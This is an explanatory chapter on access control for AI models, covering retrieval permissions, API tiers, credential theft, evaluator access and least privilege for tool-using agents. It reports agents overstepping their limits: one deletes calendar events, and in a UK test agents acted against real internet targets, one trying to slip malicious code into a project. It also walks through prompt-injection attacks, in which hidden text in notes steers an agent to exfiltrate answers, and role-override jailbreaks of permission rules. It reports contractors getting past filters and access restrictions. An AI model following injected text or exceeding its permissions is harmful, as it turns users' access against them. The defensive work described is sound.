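In one test, Llama 3.1 8B answered short factual questions from ten subject areas, with access to two areas at a time. An adapter trained on both permitted areas together gave exactly correct answers 59 percentage points more often than an adapter trained on other areas. The advantage was 20 points with two adapters running side by side and 18 points with merged adapters. These smaller gaps reflect knowledge lost to interference, not leaks of restricted data.

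To check the separation, Jayaraman and colleagues tried to identify, from the model's behaviour, the collection used to train its active adapter. With one collection active, the scores on four datasets ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, where 1.00 means perfect identification. A high score shows that the system switched on the right adapter. The main reason to expect no leakage is that the model computes its answer without the adapters trained on forbidden collections. The method does not support deep hierarchies of overlapping permissions.

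*AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) selects the permitted adapters whose data most closely matches the question and combines their answers without extra training. It performed as well as or better than other ways of mixing adapters.

Some designs use whole sections of a model instead of small adapters. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained one "expert" for each group of restricted data and ran only the experts that the access policy allowed. This added 1.9 percent overhead when running the model. Accuracy improved by 38 percent on text and 44 to 62 percent on code because the model could learn from restricted data.

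*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to organisations that cannot share data. Each owner trains an expert alongside a fixed public model and contributes only the expert, which can be removed later if the owner withdraws. Adding the experts improved on the public model by an average of 41 percent across 31 tasks. The combined model had up to 37 billion weights, with 20 billion in use at once, and the datasets were mostly public stand-ins for private data. An expert can memorise its training data, so its file needs an access control list at least as strict as the data's.

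### Steering one model by the user's permissions

Two methods from 2026 use one model for all users and adjust its internal activity to match each user's permissions. They address a different leak, in which the model's input already contains restricted text and its output could reveal that text to users who lack permission.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, compared a model's activity with and without a statement of the user's permissions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80 percent of the variation. They trained a small correction within such directions for each permission level, then asked questions about medical and administrative records. The table gives the share of answers that revealed restricted information:

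| Control | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules written in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| PERMIT's best version | 0.0% | 2.5% |

PERMIT increased the number of weights by less than 0.002 percent and took 0.01 to 0.14 seconds longer per answer than putting rules in the prompt. When the researchers told Llama to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator, PERMIT leaked in 1 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for rules in the prompt.

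*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires no training. It records the model's average activity for each department's permissions, then pushes the model's activity towards the average for the user's department and away from the others. If the activity is too far from what the user's permissions allow, the system refuses to answer. Across three models, impersonating a more privileged role succeeded in 8 to 10 percent of attempts, compared with about 90 percent without any control and 28 to 31 percent with written rules. Answers took 10 to 25 percent longer.

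These are large improvements, but an access control list is supposed to block every forbidden request, and an attacker who fails once can keep trying. Sun and colleagues recommend using their method alongside ordinary access controls because it offers no formal guarantee. A company is safer if the model never receives restricted text when answering someone who isn't allowed to read it.

### Looking documents up at question time

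In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, the system looks up documents relevant to a user's question and adds their text to the model's prompt. To do this, it splits documents into passages and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the question the same way and finds the passages with the closest vectors.

Retrieved documents remain separate from the model's weights, so they can keep their access control lists. Wutschitz and colleagues show that if the base model was trained only on public data and the system retrieves only documents the user may read, forbidden documents cannot affect the answer. Permission changes can take effect at the next question, without retraining.

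They also compared the approaches by asking GPT-3 to predict the abstracts of scientific articles, treating each article as readable only by its authors. On 50 articles from one collection, with the first tenth of each abstract supplied, the perplexities were:

| Approach | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 10.6 |
| One model fine-tuned on all articles | 10.4 |
| A separate model for each group of authors | 8.5 |
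| Retrieval from the authors' articles | 8.4 |

Retrieval did about as well as separate models and did not require training them. The permitted documents included the article whose abstract the model had to predict, which made the task easier for both approaches. In a larger test without that article, retrieval still scored 9.7, compared with 10.9 for the public model.

Segal and colleagues point out that a model learns less about an organisation's style and vocabulary from retrieval than from training. A company can use both, with retrieval for facts in documents whose permitted readers change often and adapters for general skills learned from a few stable collections.

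When several people write a document together, the system should retrieve only files that all of them are allowed to read. Otherwise the assistant could put the contents of one author's private files into text that the others see.

The store of vectors also needs protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that somebody can turn a vector back into most of its original text, so anyone who can read the store can in effect read the documents. Some early vector databases did not require a login. In an asset register, the store belongs in the same grade as the most sensitive document it covers.

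### Filtering before or after the search

The system can search only the passages the user may read, or search everything and then discard the forbidden results. The second method is easier to add to an existing search engine, but it can ruin the answer even if no restricted information leaks.

Suppose a company has 10,000 passages, and a support agent may read 1,000 of them. The agent asks why a customer's fine-tuned model has started refusing questions about loans. The search returns the ten closest passages. Nine come from restricted incident reports, so the filter removes them, leaving only a ticket from 3 March that lists a badly written prompt as the cause.

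The model repeats that explanation, and nothing in its prompt indicates that anything is missing. But a ticket from 9 March, which the agent is also allowed to read, records the real cause as a mislabelled training file. That ticket was fourteenth in the search results, so the system never considered it. If the system had filtered first, both tickets would have been among the agent's ten results, and the model could have given the later explanation.

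One survivor out of ten is what this company should expect on average if permitted passages are scattered at random. The chance that none survives is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. To compensate, the system can fetch more results before filtering. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, multiply the number by

λ = ⌈passages in the index / passages in the index that the user may read⌉

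Here λ is 10, so the system should fetch 100 results to end up with about ten. It would still get fewer than ten about 45 percent of the time, again assuming that permitted passages are scattered randomly among the results. In practice, passages on the same subject tend to have the same permissions. A question about a security incident may match hundreds of restricted passages before the first permitted one, in which case the multiplier will be far too small.

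Fetching more results takes time. A fast search keeps a list of candidates as it works, perhaps 50 for a ten-result query, and λ would raise that to 500. Separate indexes for each role avoid the extra work but duplicate every shared passage. In tests reported in *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), these indexes took 27 times as much storage as a single index. The HoneyBee system duplicates only some passages, and it ran up to six times as fast as filtering results after the search while using 1.4 times as much storage.

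Han and colleagues' method was 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee in some tests, but they found that searching a shared index and then filtering the results is more efficient for users who are allowed to read most of the data. For the support agent, the system could compare the question with all 1,000 permitted passages, since a full scan is quick on small collections.

Whichever method a company uses, ordinary software must remove forbidden passages before the model receives them. Telling the model to ignore them is a much weaker protection, and Sun and colleagues still found leaks when they tested written rules. The interface can warn the agent that it found only one relevant document, but it should not say that it hid nine others, because that would reveal that restricted reports on the subject exist.

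Some systems also follow links from one retrieved document to related records. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks permissions each time the system follows a link. Without these checks, a permitted ticket could lead the system to a restricted report.

### Old permissions, caches and summaries

Search systems often copy each document's access control list into their own index to filter results quickly. If the list is copied at 2 a.m. every day and an administrator removes a contractor's access to a document at 9 a.m., the contractor can keep getting answers from that document for another 17 hours.

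A second check closes most of this gap. The system uses the copied list to find ten candidate documents, then checks in the document store whether the user may still read each one. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also describes checking permissions again just before the text enters the model. An outdated copy of the list can still hide documents that the user has just gained permission to read, which makes the answer worse but doesn't expose a secret.

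Cached answers can bypass both checks. Suppose a manager asks about planned redundancies and the system caches the answer. An employee who later asks the same question gets the manager's answer, even though a new search with the employee's permissions would have found nothing. The system should reuse an answer only after checking that the new user may read every document behind it. The retrieval step can record those documents when it adds their passages to the prompt.

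Summaries need the same treatment. A weekly summary of the engineering notes, tickets and security reports contains information from all three, so in the earlier example only four people should be able to read it. If the summarising program saves it to a folder that all 83 can open, the summary takes on the folder's permissions and all 83 can read it, despite the restrictions on its sources. Anyone who loses access to a source should also lose access to summaries made from it, unless a person has reviewed the summary and approved it for wider release.

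If a user asks a follow-up question, the system may send the saved conversation back to the model, including passages that the user has since lost permission to read. The system should first recheck the user's access to those passages and remove any that are now forbidden, along with answers that relied on them.

Filtering documents by who may read them does not show whether they are trustworthy. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that an attacker could quietly give a victim access to a false document, which the victim's assistant might then retrieve and use. The risk is greater if the assistant is an AI agent that can also act on what it reads. One defence is to give each document a second label that records who wrote or approved it, and to let users restrict a search to sources they trust.

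## Restricting access to deployed models

Most people who use a model never access its weights or training data, only a deployment interface such as a chat product or an application programming interface (API). The labelling contractor in the access matrix had permission to "call" this interface. But commercial interfaces can offer much more than answers to prompts, and a company has to decide who gets each function.

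### The operations an interface can offer

| Operation | Who might need it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Every user | Harmful answers, or mass collection of answers to train a copy |
| Read token probabilities | Researchers measuring the model's confidence | A copy needs fewer queries |
| Fine-tune | Customers with specialised work | Training removes the model's safety behaviour |
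| Turn off safety filters | Vetted biologists and security testers | Dangerous answers reach the user |
| Change the system prompt | The team that runs a product | The product behaves differently for all its users |
| Read logs | Support staff and abuse investigators | Customers' secrets leak |
| Replace the model | The release process | Everyone gets an untested or sabotaged model |

These dangers differ too much for one permission to cover all seven operations. For example, an ordinary answer reveals only that the model chose "yes", while token probabilities also show how close the alternatives came, such as 0.52 for "yes" and 0.48 for "no". That extra information helps with distillation, which means training a new model to imitate another's outputs. A company can offer text to everyone and probabilities only to customers who have a use for them.

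Fine-tuning needs its own permission because its effects last. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) contrast it with jailbreaking in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence research institute RUSI. A jailbreak is an input that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. It leaves the model unchanged and its effect ends with the session, but altering the model itself affects everyone who uses it afterwards. A customer's fine-tuning job should therefore write only to that customer's own variant of the model.

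Some operations need to be divided further. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a product's developer places before each user's messages. Changing it alters the product, but reading it is also sensitive because an attacker who knows the instructions can write prompts to defeat them. A support agent may need only the time and error code of a failed request from the logs, while someone investigating abuse needs the conversation.

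### One request from key to quota

Suppose a bank uses a company's model in a customer-support chatbot, and the bank's fraud team fine-tunes its own variant. The bank has one account with two projects, `support` and `fraud`. The chatbot's server sends a question to `model-4` and asks for the answer with token probabilities. It includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the program making the request. The interface then runs these checks:

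1. **Key.** The key is valid and belongs to the chatbot's service account.
2. **Account.** The bank's account is open, and its contract covers queries, token probabilities and fine-tuning.
3. **Project.** The key belongs to `support`, so the fraud team's permissions do not apply.
4. **Model.** `support` may use `model-4`. A request for the fraud team's variant would fail here.
5. **Operation.** `support` may query the model but may not read token probabilities, so the interface refuses the request.

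The bank's developer changes the request to ask for text only. It now passes the fifth check and reaches the last one, the quota. `support` may send 2,000 requests a day and has sent 1,140, so the model answers.

Each level in this design can only take permissions away, as a permissions boundary does in AWS:

effective permissions = account ∩ project ∩ key

An administrator who accidentally gives a key too many permissions therefore cannot take it beyond the project's limits.

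The checks have to run on every route to the model, which may include an API, a chat site, a testing console, several cloud providers and a platform for contractors. If one route skips the fifth check, its users can perform operations that the other routes would block.

### What a stolen credential opens

Many API keys work until someone cancels them. Developers paste them into code and settings files, where a thief may find them months later. The alternative is a short-lived credential tied to a workload, meaning a particular program running in a particular place. The chatbot's server proves its identity to the cloud platform that runs it and receives a token that expires after, for example, an hour. The server requests a new token whenever it needs one, so developers don't have to store a permanent key in the code.

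Suppose the bank takes 30 days to notice a theft. Its whole account may send 20,000 requests a day, and the interface spreads the chatbot's 2,000 evenly over 24 hours:

| Stolen credential | What it opens | Time | Most requests the thief can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent key for the account | Both projects, including fine-tuning | 30 days | 600,000 |
| Permanent key for `support` | Queries to `model-4` | 30 days | 60,000 |
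| One-hour token for the chatbot | Queries to `model-4` | Up to 1 hour | 83 |

The last figure is correct only if the quota applies hourly. With only a daily limit, a thief could send all 2,000 requests before the token expired.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and gains a real improvement on tests of high-risk abilities. A thief with the permanent `support` key could collect that many in five days by using the whole quota. This would stop the chatbot working, so a careful thief would use half the quota and take ten days.

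Short-lived tokens protect much less if the thief can also get new ones. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. They took both access tokens and refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens. Hurel and colleagues recount that the attackers then took large volumes of data and searched it for passwords and cloud keys. An intruder who controls the bank's server can likewise keep requesting tokens as the bank's chatbot. To stop a thief from using a token elsewhere, the interface can also require proof that the caller holds a private key that never leaves the server.

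A stolen credential passes every check in the list above, so the company has to look for unusual behaviour. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes misuse of its models through stolen business credentials as hard to detect without monitoring traffic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had caught several attacks on customers through their own accounts only by comparing many requests over time.

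Such comparisons require stored requests, and some customers have contracts under which Anthropic stores nothing. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise that keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. It planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn, and promised eligible customers zero retention on its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models until then. This gives customers more control over who reads their logs, but an intruder with administrative access to a customer's cloud might be able to delete the evidence unless the storage prevents changes to past entries.

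### Access tiers

Companies usually sort users into tiers and give each tier a different set of operations. Anthropic sells one set of weights in two tiers. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has filters that cover more subjects than those of Claude Mythos 5. At launch, only organisations invited to a programme for securing critical software could use Mythos. If Fable's filters detect a request related to hacking, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking ability.

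The boundary between these tiers is weaker than an ordinary access control list, which can block every request for Mythos by name. It depends on a filter that has to classify each conversation, and a user who gets past the filter has much of what the vetted tier offers.

Anthropic said in 2025 that before exempting customers from its output filters, it manually checked whether each organisation was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies and had adequate information security. The security check matters because anyone who breaks into an exempt customer's systems gets the exemption too.

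A developer can give employees the public version of a model by default and grant unfiltered access through a separate role, with an expiry date, for tasks that need it, such as testing the filters. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described work on controls to stop employees accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. Contractors usually need even less access than employees. For example, a contractor who compares pairs of finished answers needs to read them and record a choice, but does not need to send the model prompts.

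### How much access outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators test whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards work. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access for them:

- **AL1:** the evaluator sends prompts, sees the answers and gets basic documentation.
- **AL2:** the evaluator also gets partial access to the model's internals, such as token probabilities, or can fine-tune it.
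- **AL3:** the evaluator can inspect everything, including the weights, the training data and the model's activations (the values it computes while processing an input).

Giving evaluators deeper access to a model can produce better evidence about what it can do. If a model fails a test of hacking skill, an evaluator who sees only its answers may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safety training is suppressing the skill. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks can help the evaluator find out. But permission to fine-tune would also let a dishonest evaluator, or someone who has stolen an evaluator's password, remove the safety training for other purposes.

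Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are some of their ratings:

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Getting around safety controls | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
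| Access that outlasts the work | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Hurel and colleagues concluded that changing a model's internals carries the most risk overall, but that even the most basic access carries some. They based their risk ratings, which they call indicative, on published research, reported incidents and discussions with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

The "not applicable" rating in the last row looks wrong, because an evaluator who can still read the weights after the contract ends could copy them. The ratings also treat ordinary answers and token probabilities as one kind of access, although the probabilities belong to a deeper level. A company would do better to use the table as a list of risks to consider than to copy its ratings.

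The table does include ways to give evaluators deep access more safely. An evaluator who needs to fine-tune a model can work on a separate copy inside the developer's environment, so that any tampering affects only that copy. An evaluator who needs activations can get them through a function that returns nothing else. Hurel and colleagues also recommend hardware security keys, logged sessions, credentials that expire automatically, and a check of the evaluator's security before access begins. They make the developer responsible for technical controls and both sides responsible for contract terms, such as deleting the data afterwards.

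Giving evaluators the model files is much riskier than giving them access through an interface, which the developer can close. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not control what happened to the files once it had sent them, even though it had chosen who received them.

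Giving evaluators too little access is also a problem. Developers that sign the European Commission's code promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to model versions without safety measures where appropriate. "Sufficient" has no agreed definition, so a cautious developer can offer very little.

An evaluator who can only query a model can still cause harm if the model has its safeguards turned off and can access the internet. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and other models this way. It ran one challenge 122 times, according to ai.rud.is, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious one, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The institute had permission to turn off the safeguards, but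 that permission is much safer if the model cannot reach outside systems. After incidents in external test environments, Anthropic asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

### Contractors without biological-weapons filters

Anthropic pays outside vendors whose staff talk to its models and rate the answers. In May 2025, it began deploying models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons, but the filters did not run on the vendors' platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to the company's August report, cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vendors vetted these people themselves, and many had no screening that could stop even someone seeking help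 with known types of chemical or biological weapon.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so reviewers received no warnings. The setting gave every contractor on the platforms two permissions that should have been separate. Red-teamers, who are paid to provoke harmful answers, may need the filters off, but other contractors don't, and neither group needs the logging off.

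Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its previous risk report in February 2026, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). Neither Clubic nor The Next Web describes how the company found the gap or what it changed to close it. Anthropic had kept transcripts of the conversations, so it was able to have another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message the contractors had sent.

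Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring as far as Sonnet's judgment can be trusted. Reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag would help show how much it missed. Anthropic also argued that most conversations were too short to help much with a weapon. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, disputes the general assumption that short conversations can't help much, because someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

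The February report did not count the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the biological and chemical risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said other gaps like this one were now more likely. A company can look for such gaps by listing every route to its models and regularly sending through each one a harmless test phrase that the filters are set to block. If the model answers, or no entry appears in the log, the route needs fixing.

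### Vendor staff who reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic's report describes another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in one platform to obtain an API key. The key gave them access to models unrelated to their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, an early version that Anthropic was offering only to selected partners. Access was possible for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them, without biological filters.

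Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not reach any weights or customer data.

The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, probably describes the same incident. In that account, members of a private Discord group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. They used one member's contractor credentials and information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI startup. They reportedly built simple websites with the model and did not use it for cyberattacks. Of the possible uses, thezvi was most worried about distillation, much more than about biological weapons.

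Anthropic cancelled the access quickly, but Mythos Preview had already been exposed for about 340 hours, so faster cancellation would have made almost no difference. Short-lived credentials might not have helped much either, since the contractors could perhaps have used the same flaw to get new ones. Limiting each vendor's keys to the models in its current assignment would have blocked access to Mythos Preview even before anyone discovered the theft.

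### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order cited national security and applied "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it also covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens.

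The government acted after Amazon found what officials considered a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level abilities, according to the CNN report *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and other public models had similar weaknesses. The dispute was partly about the boundary between the two tiers, which depended on filters.

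As an attribute rule, the order would look simple:

```
allow user to query fable-5
  if user.nationality = US
```

Anthropic instead turned both models off for every customer, "to ensure compliance", and asked Amazon's cloud service to do the same for all users in all regions. Anthropic probably did this because it did not know most users' nationalities. A business account identifies the company that pays. If the bank's chatbot sends questions from thousands of people through one service account, the account does not identify who asked each question or their nationality. A network address gives a rough location, but the order covered foreigners living in the United States and did not cover Americans abroad.

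Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 700 of them American, and has confirmed the nationality of only 50, all Americans. Under default deny, it serves those 50 and refuses the other 950, including 650 Americans whom the order would allow. If it refuses only people it knows to be foreign, it serves all 300 foreigners and breaks the order. The service lacks information about its users, which better software for evaluating the rule would not provide.

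Access returned in stages. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated 26 June allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). A list of approved organisations is much easier to enforce than a rule about nationality, because a company already knows which organisations its accounts belong to. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

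The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order easier to follow, but they would require checks on a great many people who only want to use a chatbot. Businesses that build products on a model would also have to check their own users and send the result with each request. That result could be just "US national", "foreign national" or "unknown", so that the model's developer would not have to store those users' passports.

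## Limiting what an AI agent can do with its tools

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a file system, a browser or an email account, and each call needs permission. The easiest way to grant these permissions is to let the agent log in as its user. Suppose the evaluation lead at the small AI company does this, then asks an agent to email the evaluation team a summary of run 12's arithmetic results. The agent only needs to read a few records and send one message, but the lead's account also lets it read the benchmark's answers, email anyone and delete the whole mailbox.

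This breaks least privilege, but the right set of permissions is hard to choose in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent takes instructions in ordinary language, and the next instruction may require quite different permissions.

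Many services also give agents either full access or none. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to add one calendar event and has to give it the whole calendar interface. If the user later asks it to find room for a meeting, it may delete existing events to do so. No attacker is involved, and every call is within the agent's permissions. OpenAI tightened permissions for its research work after its July 2026 incident.

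### Prompt injection

Excess permissions become more dangerous when an email, web page or document that the agent reads contains a prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions hidden in that material as if its user had written them. If it does, it becomes a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, and uses its user's permissions for the attacker.

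*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces one such attack through two agents. A user asks the first agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The first agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call. The service can identify the caller but cannot detect that the payment request came from a stranger's email.

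An agent cannot avoid this by ignoring every instruction it finds while working. For example, it has to follow a tool's manual to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues also describe an agent that is summarising one software issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and sensibly reads both.

Developers can train models to resist malicious instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model makes the right decision 99 percent of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1 percent. Ordinary software outside the model should therefore make the final decision on a tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the common agent frameworks it audited restrict which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorize each call.

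### Five places to set limits

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five limits. For the evaluation summary, they might look like this:

| What to limit | Limit for this task | Risk without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent sees | It can read scores and notes and send email | It tries to delete emails |
| When it may call them | It may send one email, after reading the scores | It keeps sending after the task is done |
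| Which arguments it may use | Run 12 only, and the evaluation team as recipient | It sends the summary to a stranger |
| How much data returns | Total scores, without the test questions | Confidential questions end up in the email |
| What it may pass to another agent | A helper that draws a chart gets the scores but no email access | The helper can send email too |

An agent that is only summarising an email does not need tools that send, forward or delete email. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding such tools until the agent needs them and a trusted step has established certain facts, such as that the user has confirmed the recipient. On the paper's own benchmark, this eliminated calls to high-risk tools caused by injected text, and the agents still completed tasks that required authorization. The defence failed when injected text could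 itself mark a recipient as confirmed. It also does not stop an agent from misusing a tool it has legitimately received.

Surapani and colleagues note that a tool call may be appropriate at the first step of a task but not at the fiftieth, if the user has since changed the instructions or the agent has read something malicious. An expiry time on the agent's token only partly helps, because the task may finish long before the token expires.

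The arguments an agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient of an email, often matter more than its permission to use the tool. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user who is tired of prompts chooses "always allow" for a search tool while working in a sales folder. The tool can then search the user's whole home directory without another prompt.

Anything a tool returns to the model may turn up in a later message or call, so it is safer to remove confidential fields before the model receives them. Agents can also include unnecessary private details in tool calls and in messages to other agents. *ToolMinimize* (2026) presents software that removes these details. Its 90 test scenarios used simulated model behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how well the software would work with real agents.

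When an AI agent delegates work, each helper agent should get only the permissions its part of the job requires. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which software limits the permissions for the whole task before any agent reads text from the code repository. The main agent can give each helper a share of those permissions but nothing beyond them, so text that it reads later cannot raise the limit.

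A company also has to decide where to run the checks. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the mail server or database, which can often confirm only that a credential is valid. They recommend using checks at several layers.

### The intersection rule

An agent acting for someone should be able to do only what the user, the agent and the task all allow:

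permitted calls = user ∩ agent ∩ task

Each of the three sets prevents a different problem. The user's permissions matter most when many people share one agent. Without this limit, an agent with access to every project could show a contractor documents they shouldn't see, just as a coding assistant can reveal restricted code. The agent's own permissions let the company forbid the agent from doing things that its users may do, such as reading benchmark answers. The task's permissions exclude any access the current job does not need. If the agent delegates part of the job, the helper gets only the task permissions that its subtask requires.

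AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* advises companies to check every tool call against a policy, using the identities of both the agent and the user who started the request. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and narrow role may access or change more data than its owner intended. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines an upper limit on the permissions for the agent's role, a classifier that determines what the current task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations.

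The rule is difficult to enforce with ordinary credentials. A token that permits `email.send` does not record who asked for the email, who should receive it or what task it belongs to. Surapani and colleagues found that the major cloud providers' permission systems can identify an agent and restrict it to certain categories of tools, but do not pass on to the receiving service what the human user delegated.

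### One task and five tool calls

The company could write this policy for the evaluation summary:

```
refuse every call that no rule allows

for every task this agent does
  A  forbid read_answers
  B  forbid send_email   if any recipient is outside the company

for this task
  1  allow read_scores   if run = 12
  2  allow read_notes    if run = 12
  3  allow send_email    if recipient = evaluation-team
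                            and attachments = none
                            and emails_sent = 0

a forbid rule overrides any allow rule
```

Rules A and B set limits on the agent, and rules 1 to 3 set limits for the task. Each service checks the lead's own permissions as usual.

The agent starts by reading the scores and then the notes on run 12. A contractor has pasted text from a website into those notes, and it contains a hidden instruction to send the arithmetic answers and the summary to an outside address. The agent falls for it and tries to obey before finishing its real task:

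| Tool call | Lead may | Agent may | Task allows | Result and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read run 12's scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed by rule 1 |
| 2. Read the notes on run 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed by rule 2 |
| 3. Read the arithmetic answers | Yes | No | No | Refused: rule A forbids it, and no task rule allows it |
| 4. Email the summary to the outside address | Yes | No | No | Refused: rule B forbids outside recipients, and rule 3 allows only the team |
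| 5. Email the summary to the evaluation team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed by rule 3 |

If the agent had inherited the lead's access, all five calls would have succeeded. Its narrower access stopped the two harmful ones without anyone needing to detect the hidden instruction.

The policy does not check whether the summary is true. If the hidden text had told the agent to report a higher score, the fifth call would have sent the false score to the team. To prevent this, the company could use ordinary software to copy the scores into the email and let the agent write only the commentary. The company should also check who is on the team's mailing list, which might include an outside firm.

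### Progent's rules on tool calls

Progent is a program that checks each tool call against rules much like these. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give each rule four parts: whether it allows or forbids, the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and what to do after a refusal. For example:

```
allow send_email
  when recipient = "evaluation-team" and attachments.length = 0
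  fallback: return "Not allowed. Continue with the user's task."
```

Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and refuses any call that no rule allows. After a refusal, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message that lets the agent drop a malicious step and carry on, as in the example above.

A person can write the rules, but by default a language model writes them from the user's request, before it sees any outside text. Some tasks need more permissions as they proceed. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read messages and post. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the messages contains an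 injected request to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email.

Progent has to distinguish useful changes to the policy from dangerous ones. After a tool call, a model first decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy P′ to replace the old one, P. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, then tests whether

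A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. In the example, somebody has to approve the permissions to read messages and post on Slack. The later restriction to one Slack name takes effect at once, but permission to email a stranger would need approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning an agent's permissions cannot expand unless somebody approves.

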